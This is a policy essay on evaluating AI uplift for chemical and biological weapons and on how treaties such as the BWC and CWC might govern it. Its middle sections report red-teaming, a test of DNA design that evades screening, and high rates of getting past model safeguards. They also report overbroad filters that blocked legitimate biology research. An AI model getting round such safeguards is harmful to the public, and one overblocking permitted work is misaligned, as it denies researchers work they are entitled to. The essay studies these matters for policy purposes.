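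Both teams used models from about the same period, so their results probably differ mostly because of the tasks. Models often gave the laboratory participants wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. A developer that relied on written tests alone in 2025 would have overestimated the danger. But the laboratory result may be out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since August 2025 and nobody has published a trial of this size with them.

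### When a difference counts as uplift

Researchers still have to decide how large a difference must be before a developer should act on it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set out an explicit rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and applied it to a model before its release. Most of them worked at Amazon, and the rest at the consultancy Nemesys Insights.

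In one study, 527 people with some relevant education but no expertise were each asked to write a plan for an attack. One group had only the internet, another had an AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. With these three groups, the study could measure how much the model helped people write a new plan and, separately, how much it helped them improve an existing one.

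Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it passes two tests. First, the difference between groups must be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, if specialists graded plans on twenty measures and the model affected none of them, one measure on average would look significant by chance. The correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each of the twenty measures would have to be significant at the 0.25 per cent level. Second, the improvement must be at least a tenth of the scale, which means one point on an 11-point accuracy scale or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. Both tests apply to new plans and to revised ones.

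Only the radiological plans exceeded the threshold. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 per cent of the assisted chemical plans, but those plans were not materially better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. The developer changed the model's training and content filters, repeated the test before broad release, and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold in any field. A company whose framework leaves out radiological weapons, as Anthropic's has since February, might never have run the test that revealed the radiological risk.

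The rule makes false alarms unlikely but could miss a real effect, since each group had only 35 to 49 people per type of weapon. For weapons, missing a danger is much worse than adding an unnecessary filter. Anthropic applied the opposite burden of proof to Claude Opus 4, acting because it could not rule uplift out. Two developers with identical results could therefore reach opposite decisions, although Gupta and colleagues report that the developer using this rule also added protections where results came close to the threshold.

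### Specialists as attackers

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get as much dangerous help from a model as they can, usually from a version without refusals, and then rate that help. This can reveal abilities that prepared questions don't test for, but the results depend heavily on a few people's opinions. Anthropic reported that when three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, the successor released in September 2026, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third scored it zero. The biologists' median rating was that it saves an expert meaningful time.

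Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, released with the model, also describes small trials. Five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced AI user, wrote scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps when tested. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Comparisons this small can suggest what to study further, but they can't measure uplift precisely. Nobody tried the designs in a laboratory, so even the best-rated ones might have failed.

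### A decision with its numbers

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached either of two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic had set levels it would treat as notable for its automated tests.

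| Test | Level that Anthropic treated as notable | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (CB-1) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades order screening (CB-1) | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | Above three quarters of 57 human participants | Passed |
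| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble (CB-2) | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

The CB-1 results were mixed, and Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had passed. The company treated the threshold as crossed, as it had for earlier models. The public version, Fable 5, therefore had filters that blocked requests for help with such weapons.

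The decision on CB-2 was closer. The most important evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Against this, Anthropic cited the model's weakness at original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, including a tendency to carry out plans in which it had found flaws.

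Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and added new safeguards anyway. When Fable 5's filters detected advanced biology in a request, the company's apps passed the request to an older, weaker model. Only approved users with beneficial projects would have access to the full biological abilities, through Mythos 5.

The new filters were active from the first day of release because Anthropic had the results before anyone outside could use the model. They also blocked a lot of legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that on 7 August, 59 days after release, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In two months, a developer had measured a danger, restricted a model and lifted most of the excess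 restrictions. OpenAI moved even faster when it concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in a new model and announced this the next day.

No single score settled the CB-2 question, however. Anthropic's staff weighed the evidence, and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The same problem arose with Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can follow Anthropic's reasoning but can't check whether the company kept to a rule it had set in advance.

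### Whether the safeguards hold

A test of safeguards measures how often a model gives dangerous help it is supposed to refuse. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found failure rates on weapons-related requests ranging from 2 per cent for the best combination of model and method to 96 per cent for the worst. They work for a company that sells AI security, and an unsafe answer is not necessarily useful. But the range is wide enough to show that good protection was possible in 2025 and that some developers did not provide it. Similarly, nearly 90 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

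One company's safeguards don't cover another company's model, so someone refused by Fable 5 can try a competitor's model or an open-weight one. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag in ability, since a weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that occasionally answers a request it should refuse. It matters more as other developers catch up.

Safeguards can also fail by being too strict. Anthropic prioritized broad coverage over precision so it could launch Fable 5 sooner, but this hindered biologists. Anthropic later explained that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart, but maintained that the model could give a malicious person significant uplift. A public regulator would face the same trade-off, although it could at least hear from biologists before deciding.

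Governments are the hardest attackers for a company to keep out. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. It did not think any state was giving this priority. A company can make theft harder, but it cannot stop a government from running a weapons programme. The BWC at least forbids such programmes, so safeguards on models cannot replace the treaty, even if they work perfectly against amateurs.

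### What a treaty text could hold

The definition of CB-2 is general enough that diplomats could put it in a treaty almost unchanged, but the tests used to apply it would suit a treaty much less well. If negotiators had set a limit at the experts' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test, it would not distinguish between Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which scored between 0.47 and 0.57, all more than twice that average. Gupta and colleagues likewise expect to have to recalibrate their scoring and thresholds as models improve.

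Replacing a test also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. In June, the graders of the crop exercise estimated that the models saved an average of 72.5 working days. In the November exercise, which used bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), the estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 15 days, up from 8.4 for another recent model, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. The drop from 72.5 to 15 doesn't show that the models got worse, because the task had changed. A limit written in working days would mean very little unless the text also specified the exercise, the participants and the graders.

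Models also change faster than treaty texts. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, the last announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons during the year. Treaty members would have to agree on each such change, unless they had given a technical body the power to make it.

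Secrecy is another difficulty, because a good test on pathogens is sensitive. Anthropic published only a redacted version of its August risk report. Publishing a test can also spoil it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

These are reasons to keep numbers and test questions out of a treaty. A treaty could still require states to have dangerous models tested before release, specify who must see the results, and oblige governments to act on them. Specialists could then maintain the tests confidentially.

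### Testing without leaving the decision to the company

Even if decisions are best made model by model, who should make them is a separate question. Outsiders already did some of the work for Mythos 5. SecureBio helped write the virology tests, the consultancy Deloitte supplied a panel of attackers, and the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics graded the work on genetic sequences. Anthropic chose these partners, set the levels that counted as notable, interpreted the results and decided on the safeguards. Somebody else could do those tasks too, if they had access to the model early enough.

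A government body has already done comparable work on other dangers. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and tried to break the safeguards meant to prevent them. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude, including on biology, before its release. Government testers have some advantages, because they can use classified knowledge about weapons and have no product to launch. But they may have other biases, especially if the developer is a national champion or supplies the armed forces.

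A public institute that tests models but can only advise does not give the public control, because the company still makes the decision. The American order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further than advice. It reached Anthropic by 12 June, three days after release, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026).

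The government was concerned about cybersecurity rather than biology, but it acted quickly enough to undermine the claim that only a company can act in time. Chinese critics can accept what the tests show about differences between models and still argue that public bodies should set the thresholds, see the full results and have the power to stop a release. That position is stronger than using a treaty in place of a technical test, and it resembles the checks by third parties and regulators that Li Yangchun described for China's own companies.

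Public testing would mainly answer the accountability objection, because a British institute, like a company, has no mandate from other countries. Most of those countries could not staff a laboratory to check the institute's conclusions, so joint tests of the kind Zeng and colleagues propose would suit them better.

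## The record of the biological and chemical weapons treaties

Joint tests of AI models would need an agreement between governments, and the closest precedent is discouraging. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been trying since the early 1990s to agree on how to check one another's laboratories. Defenders of company frameworks see this as evidence that treaties are too slow for AI. They also argue that treaty language is too general to settle questions about a particular model. Most of the evidence for both criticisms comes from the BWC. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record, though it also took governments a long time to negotiate.

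### Twenty-five years after the failed protocol

Nobody checked compliance with the BWC, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, went on to run a vast secret weapons programme. In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would add compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected cheating. The group's chair had a complete draft by the spring of 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats, and the talks collapsed. According to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), discussion of verification has largely stalled since then.

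Members tried again in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference, part of a series held about every five years to review the treaty, created a working group open to all of them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which covers seven areas: cooperation on peaceful biology, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The conference also asked the group to design two permanent bodies, one to advise members on science and one to organise help for poorer countries.

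The group had fifteen working days a year for four years, which adds up to twelve weeks of full-time negotiation, so a good part of the delay comes from having so little time to meet. Money is also short. The treaty's secretariat has four full-time posts, one of which ends in 2027, and the draft report would raise the number to seven.

When the group met for the ninth time, in August 2026, it had ten working days left. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had marked the draft report in green where delegations had formally agreed and in yellow where they had agreed only informally. He wanted to start by getting formal agreement on the yellow text. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, someone objected to the first yellow paragraph, and several delegations then backed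 away from wording they had accepted informally.

The work sped up once Meyer divided it among small groups, but on the last afternoon delegations could not agree whether a new advisory group "may", "should" or "will" write a report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the American delegate asked for "may", Iran's asked for "will", and France's suggested keeping all three for now. When the session closed, members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, but they adopted only a procedural report.

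That percentage overstates the negotiators' progress. The remaining text covers the disputes they postponed because they were the hardest, including how far future bodies must work by consensus. Agreement on individual paragraphs is also provisional, and no government is bound by it if the report as a whole fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that failure in December would put members back where they were in 2021.

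The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

If members adopted the October 2025 version of the draft, they would set up another working group to develop verification measures. The group would report to the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032, so members would be deciding on verification 31 years after the American rejection, unless they called a special conference earlier. The science body could start much sooner, since the Tenth Review Conference could create it in 2027.

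### Forty-five months of negotiation and of model releases

The working group first met on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its tenth session opened nearly 45 months later. In that time Anthropic alone released at least fifteen new or upgraded models, about one every three months.

| Working group session | State of the negotiations | Some models released in the preceding months |
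|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Agenda and officers agreed | GPT-4 |
| August and December 2023 | Discussion of working papers | Claude 2, Gemini |
| August and December 2024 | Plan for an early conference blocked | Claude 3, OpenAI's o1 |
| August 2025 | First combined text | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | About half the text agreed | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | About 75 per cent agreed | GPT-5.2 |
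| August 2026 | 93.5 per cent agreed | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| December 2026 | Last scheduled session opened | Astra, Mythos 5.2 |

Counting model releases makes treaties look worse than they are, because most new models, like most new DNA sequencers, change nothing that a treaty would need to address. A better comparison uses the two times Anthropic strengthened its protections because of biological risks, for Opus 4 in May 2025 and for Mythos 5 in June 2026. In the thirteen months between them, the BWC working group met for a total of four weeks.

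Some specialists on the treaty share the concern about speed. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson urges members to decide now that the new science body will study AI and the life sciences first, because otherwise they could create it and spend another year choosing its topic. Under the text delegations agreed in August, the body's review group would report to members every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. That would be fast enough to follow broad trends in what AI models can do, but much too slow to decide whether a particular model should be released.

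Treaty meetings also lose expertise when diplomats move to other postings. At the eighth session, in February 2026, perhaps only a handful of national delegates had taken the training on scientific advice that specialists offered before the 2022 conference, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). A forum that loses its knowledge of science advice in about three years would struggle to set a threshold for an AI model, so it would have to delegate that work to permanent staff.

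### How one government can stop the others

The working group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block a proposal. In late 2024 many members wanted to hold a special conference the following year and set up the science and cooperation bodies without waiting for the rest of the package. Russia alone stopped them by interpreting the group's mandate differently, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that a year later Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which then lasted one day instead of three.

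Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that have objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. The United States has caused difficulties on narrower points. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification section and opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union. It was also the only delegation to oppose a compromise on regional and gender balance in the selection of scientific experts.

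Supporters of treaties can therefore argue that particular governments chose the deadlock and that treaties don't make it inevitable. Guthrie came close to this view in February, when he wrote that just a few delegations were holding up progress. The consensus rule is also a choice, and governments have adopted other treaties by majority vote. But the governments that have done most to block the BWC include the United States and Russia, and an AI treaty that Washington could veto or decline to join would do little about American models. Governments' choices explain the delay, but that gives little reason to expect less of it next time.

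One response is to negotiate with fewer governments. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) argues that a treaty on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic at present. Governments would first need a shared fear of the danger, like the fear of nuclear war after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then a shared wish to act on it. He thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin because each additional participant makes agreement harder, but that an agreement without China would have limited value. Like Chinese critics, he opposes letting companies take part as equals of states.

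Lewis's advice conflicts with the universality objection, which calls for more participants. The BWC talks partly support him, but they also show that taking part does not guarantee much influence. When Meyer split the August session into parallel groups, some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all. Even Australia asked for more time on a paragraph because it could not attend every group. Small countries would probably face the same problem in a UN negotiation on AI, and few of them have specialists who can read a model evaluation.

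Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the threat. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. The risk of infection may deter a government with an army and a population to protect, but it is less likely to deter a small group that does not mind dying.

### China in the negotiating room

Guthrie does not name China among the persistent objectors, and China's stated position on verification has been consistent. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs expresses regret that the protocol talks failed in 2001. During the 2023–24 sessions, China submitted a working paper asking the group to discuss in detail how to establish a verification mechanism, as groundwork for restarting multilateral negotiations. The United States has given the group less in writing on verification.

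China has also stayed close to Russia, the country that has obstructed the talks most. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers issued their first joint statement on strengthening the BWC. Three years later 39 governments, most of them European but including the United States, sponsored a paper defending the special conference that Russia had blocked. China did not sponsor it, but neither did India or Brazil, so China's absence is weak evidence that it wanted to protect Russia. Still, there is no public sign that China has pressed Russia to give way.

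In August 2026 China defended a sentence in the draft report that mentioned the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China promotes. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran wanted members only to "take note" of the guidelines. China replied that an earlier version had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

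China also took a side in the long dispute over trade in biological goods. Importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the final say over what they sell. India's delegate, who was helping to mediate, said the small group on the subject had the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other, and called all of them constructive. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested after the session. Talks on AI would almost certainly lead to the same dispute, over access to restricted models rather than fermenters.

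This record does not make clear how much verification China would accept. A government risks little by supporting a verified treaty while other governments are blocking it, and no negotiation since 2001 has required China to say which of its laboratories foreigners could enter. Lewis, who is more suspicious, writes that in talks on conventional arms China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. He expects that China might negotiate on AI mainly to slow the United States down.

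Negotiators from any country could face that suspicion, since a limit on the most capable models would affect American companies first, and a limit on publishing model weights would affect Chinese companies first.

### A dangerous model under the existing rules

The charge that treaties are too general is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose a company in a BWC member state builds a model for drug research and publishes its weights, and the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. A man in another member state downloads it and starts work on the virus, intending to release it.

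Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for the hostile use of such agents. It binds states, so it does not apply directly to the man or the company. The model is not an agent or a toxin, and nobody designed it for hostile use. Neither government has broken Article I. A government that used the same model in its own weapons programme would clearly be in breach, even though the treaty does not mention AI.

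Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids member states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire them. An AI model is not a banned item, a company that releases one is not the state, and the wording on assistance does not mention individuals. Members have agreed at review conferences that the article also covers recipients below the level of the state, which helps with the lack of any mention of individuals, but a government would still have to do the transferring or helping. It is less clear whether the article would apply if officials had tested a model, found that it could help someone make these weapons and approved its release anyway. The convention has no body that could rule on whether that amounts to assistance.

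Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, the closest provision to this problem, requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If a man uses a foreign company's published technology to make such a weapon, his government must therefore outlaw the work and try to stop him. The company's government has the same duty towards weapon-makers in its own country, but the text does not make it responsible for published technology that helps someone abroad.

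Without a new treaty, a government could reasonably decide that testing AI models before release is a necessary measure, or that it is not. Another member that disagreed could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. China's arrangements show how members tend to interpret the duty. The Foreign Ministry's list of agencies that coordinate the treaty's implementation includes the defence, agriculture and science ministries and the customs service, but not the internet regulator, which oversees AI.

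Resolution 1540 does more about individuals, because the laws it requires must also punish people who help others make or acquire biological weapons. If the company knew what the man was planning and advised him, those laws should apply to it. A company that releases a model publicly usually knows nothing about a particular user, and the resolution leaves each country to decide whether carelessness counts as helping.

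The resolution requires governments to control "related materials", which include technology only if an international treaty or arrangement covers it or a country has put it on its own control list. A government could bring the weights of a dangerous model under the resolution by listing them, but it is not required to.

The man in the example is thus the only person who has clearly done something that governments must punish. No rule required anyone to test the model, tell another country about the result or hold back the weights. A company framework addresses these steps, but only for the company that wrote it. California's and Europe's laws now cover some of them too, so the lack of treaty rules on them is less serious than it was in 2024. It remains serious for developers outside those jurisdictions.

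### Why a ban on purposes gives no test for a model

The gap follows partly from the way Article I defines a biological weapon. The drafters banned agents of any type or quantity that lacks a peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden germs. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax, but the same bacteria in a bomb, or in quantities that no vaccine programme could use, are illegal.

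A rule of this kind does not go out of date. Scientists learned to splice genes shortly after the BWC opened for signature, and engineered organisms fell under the ban without an amendment. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The treaty would already cover such a virus if someone made it as a weapon.

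The criterion works because an investigator can, in principle, check who holds an agent, how much they have and what it is for. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different purposes, almost all of them peaceful. Asking what the developer intended doesn't help, because a well-meaning developer can release a dangerous model. The criterion also provides no way to accept a model that helps a beginner slightly but reject one that doubles the beginner's chance of success, as a capability threshold tries to do.

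Treaties can combine a lasting ban based on purpose with lists that change, as the CWC does. It has its own general-purpose criterion for toxic chemicals, and it has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The attack was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion. Members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

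A treaty on AI could keep its tests and thresholds in a similar annex, but 27 months would be far too long to wait for a revision. The CWC procedure could move faster. If no member objects, a change to the lists takes a little over a year when each stage uses its full time limit. By comparison, Anthropic needed about two months to correct the filters on Fable 5.

UNIDIR's panellists suggest less ambitious ways to fill the gap within the BWC. Geoffrey Otim proposes a safety framework for AI tools that design biological molecules, with common filters, access levels based on risk, and expectations for audits. Nelson would extend the treaty's voluntary codes of conduct to AI engineers, because the Tianjin Guidelines mainly cover laboratory workers. This would let China link the guidelines, which it already champions, to the release of AI models. The result would be a voluntary code for developers,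 similar to the company frameworks but encouraged by governments.

### The better record in chemistry

The CWC is the best evidence that states can agree on intrusive checks. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stocks, with OPCW inspectors watching. The American chemical industry supported the treaty even though it meant letting foreign inspectors into private plants, which weakens the claim that commercial secrets make outside inspection of a company impossible.

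Formal talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in Geneva in 1980 and took until 1992, and the treaty entered into force in 1997. Its verification system did not prevent every violation. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that Syria used sarin in 2017, more than three years after it had joined the treaty. But the investigators could collect evidence and name the government responsible, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation that could do the same.

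Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones, because they can grow bacteria from a small sample instead of acquiring tonnes of material. The same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and Fluegel reports that some specialists increasingly believe this may make true verification of the BWC impossible. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can produce biological agents. AI models, too, have both good and bad uses, but a tester can at least query a model directly and repeat the test.

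The OPCW can adapt more easily than the BWC's members can, partly because it has a technical staff of several hundred and partly because its members can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with Russia and China against, to have the organisation identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. China still objects to that work. If Beijing wants treaty bodies that keep pace with technology, it may have to accept being outvoted in them.

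The OPCW has also begun work on AI without waiting for a treaty amendment. Its staff and member states held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and a temporary group of scientific advisers has since begun to study the technology's risks and how it might help inspectors. The workshops in China are part of the same effort. All of this happened within a few years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a treaty organisation.

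So far the OPCW's work on AI consists of study, discussion and training. Its inspectors do not test AI models, and no member has authorised them to. The organisation could probably learn to advise on chemical tests for models, since it already employs chemists who know which steps in making a nerve agent are difficult. Making those tests a condition of release would require national laws or a new agreement among the members.

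### The American proposal on verification

The BWC talks received unexpected support on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty. He promised to pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and Russia called the proposal "brilliant". American governments had resisted binding verification since 2001, and Fluegel judged the remark a real shift in rhetoric.

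Very little followed. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the December session and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, described how AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he raised verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks, without connecting it to AI.

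Both governments say they want a way to verify the BWC, but China wants a negotiated protocol with legal force. Trump described an American-led effort and a technical system, without saying whether other countries would be legally obliged to submit to it. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in August 2026, which suggests that the main disagreement remains. In the same passage as his proposal, Trump also blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on reckless experiments overseas, which probably made the idea less attractive to Beijing.

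The AI system would look for signs that a government was cheating, perhaps by comparing trade records with scientific publications. It would not check what a commercial model could teach a terrorist, as company frameworks do. Fluegel suggests that the chance to export American AI could keep Trump interested, but a model supplied by an American company would raise the accountability objection in a new form. A country under suspicion would want to know who had trained the model and why it had reached its conclusion, and the company might refuse to say.

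Nelson proposes an easier first step, a trial in which members use AI to search public sources and trade data for signs of a violation that the organisers have invented. They would learn how often such a system misses a weapons programme or wrongly flags an innocent laboratory. The United States and China could take part without first settling the argument over binding rules.

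## What intergovernmental talks on AI have produced

Since August 2025, governments have created two UN bodies on AI, founded an AI organisation in Shanghai and opened a dialogue between China and the United States, without waiting for the weapons treaties to change. If states should decide what an AI model may teach people about weapons, they could have started in these bodies and talks.

| Channel | Beginnings | Who takes part | What it can produce |
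|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | A yearly report that prescribes no policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025, first met July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Discussion and summaries, no binding decisions |
| WAICO | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | 29 states | Training and cooperation projects |
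| China–US AI dialogue | Agreed May 2026, established September 2026 | Two governments | Exchanges of views, incident alerts |
| Summits on military AI | First held in 2023 | 85 countries in 2026 | Voluntary declarations |

### Two UN bodies that leave out military AI

The General Assembly set up the panel and the Global Dialogue with a single resolution. The panel reviews existing research on AI and sends the Dialogue an annual summary report. Like the reports of the UN's climate panel, it has to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The AI panel could therefore report that models help beginners with virology and say how strong the evidence is, but it could not set a threshold at which developers must act. It also cannot make a company hand over unpublished test results.

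The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain. That excludes government weapons programmes but still covers most of the weapons problem, because a terrorist who asks a chatbot about a pathogen is a civilian using a civilian product. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as the chikungunya proposal that Anthropic blocked, which came from a military laboratory but may have been ordinary medical research. A delegation that wanted to keep biological weapons off the agenda could also use the exclusion as a procedural excuse.

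The United States opposes the panel, even though the panel only writes reports. It voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, and American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This opposition matters because most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has more power over them than any other government.

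The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. Secretary-General Guterres promoted a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 1,500 submissions arrived beforehand. Most of the non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity.

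Including the countries that had no say in AI rules would make those rules more legitimate, but their governments may prefer to use their influence to seek computing power and training. This is a sensible choice for a country with little of either. A forum of 193 states could therefore work well by its own standards and still spend very little time on pathogens.

A panel that cannot prescribe rules may still lead to them later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, which was fast for diplomacy. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the first protocol to do so, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005.

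### WAICO's first members and projects

On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the organisation that China proposed in 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. The reported founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. Graylin and colleagues describe WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that invokes the principles of the UN Charter. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, where the World AI Conference opened the day after the signing.

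Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a milestone. He announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These projects could do a lot of good, but they have almost nothing to do with whether a model can help someone make a toxin. TC260 had named WAICO as the body for the much larger task of building a global governance framework.

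China is the only reported founder of WAICO with a leading AI developer. A WAICO rule on dangerous models would therefore apply mostly to Chinese companies, which Beijing can already regulate on its own. The rule could still be useful if it committed China to share its test findings with other members, since that would give outsiders some influence over Chinese developers, though none over Anthropic or OpenAI.

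Alvin Wang Graylin's assessment of WAICO for the Asia Society weighs two interpretations. Sceptics think China created WAICO as a rival to the UN, to set standards before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others point out that WAICO's agenda closely matches that of the fund Guterres wants, so the two could merge their work. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about the intent but not the substance, and recommends that Western governments take part as observers. If the sceptics are right about the intent, China is itself distancing its policy somewhat from the UN, though Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that he did not see WAICO as a threat.

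### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest commitment on weapons of mass destruction from the two governments' contacts on AI, but it concerns the use of weapons they already own. The planned second round of talks never took place after Donald Trump returned to office, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an article by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre.

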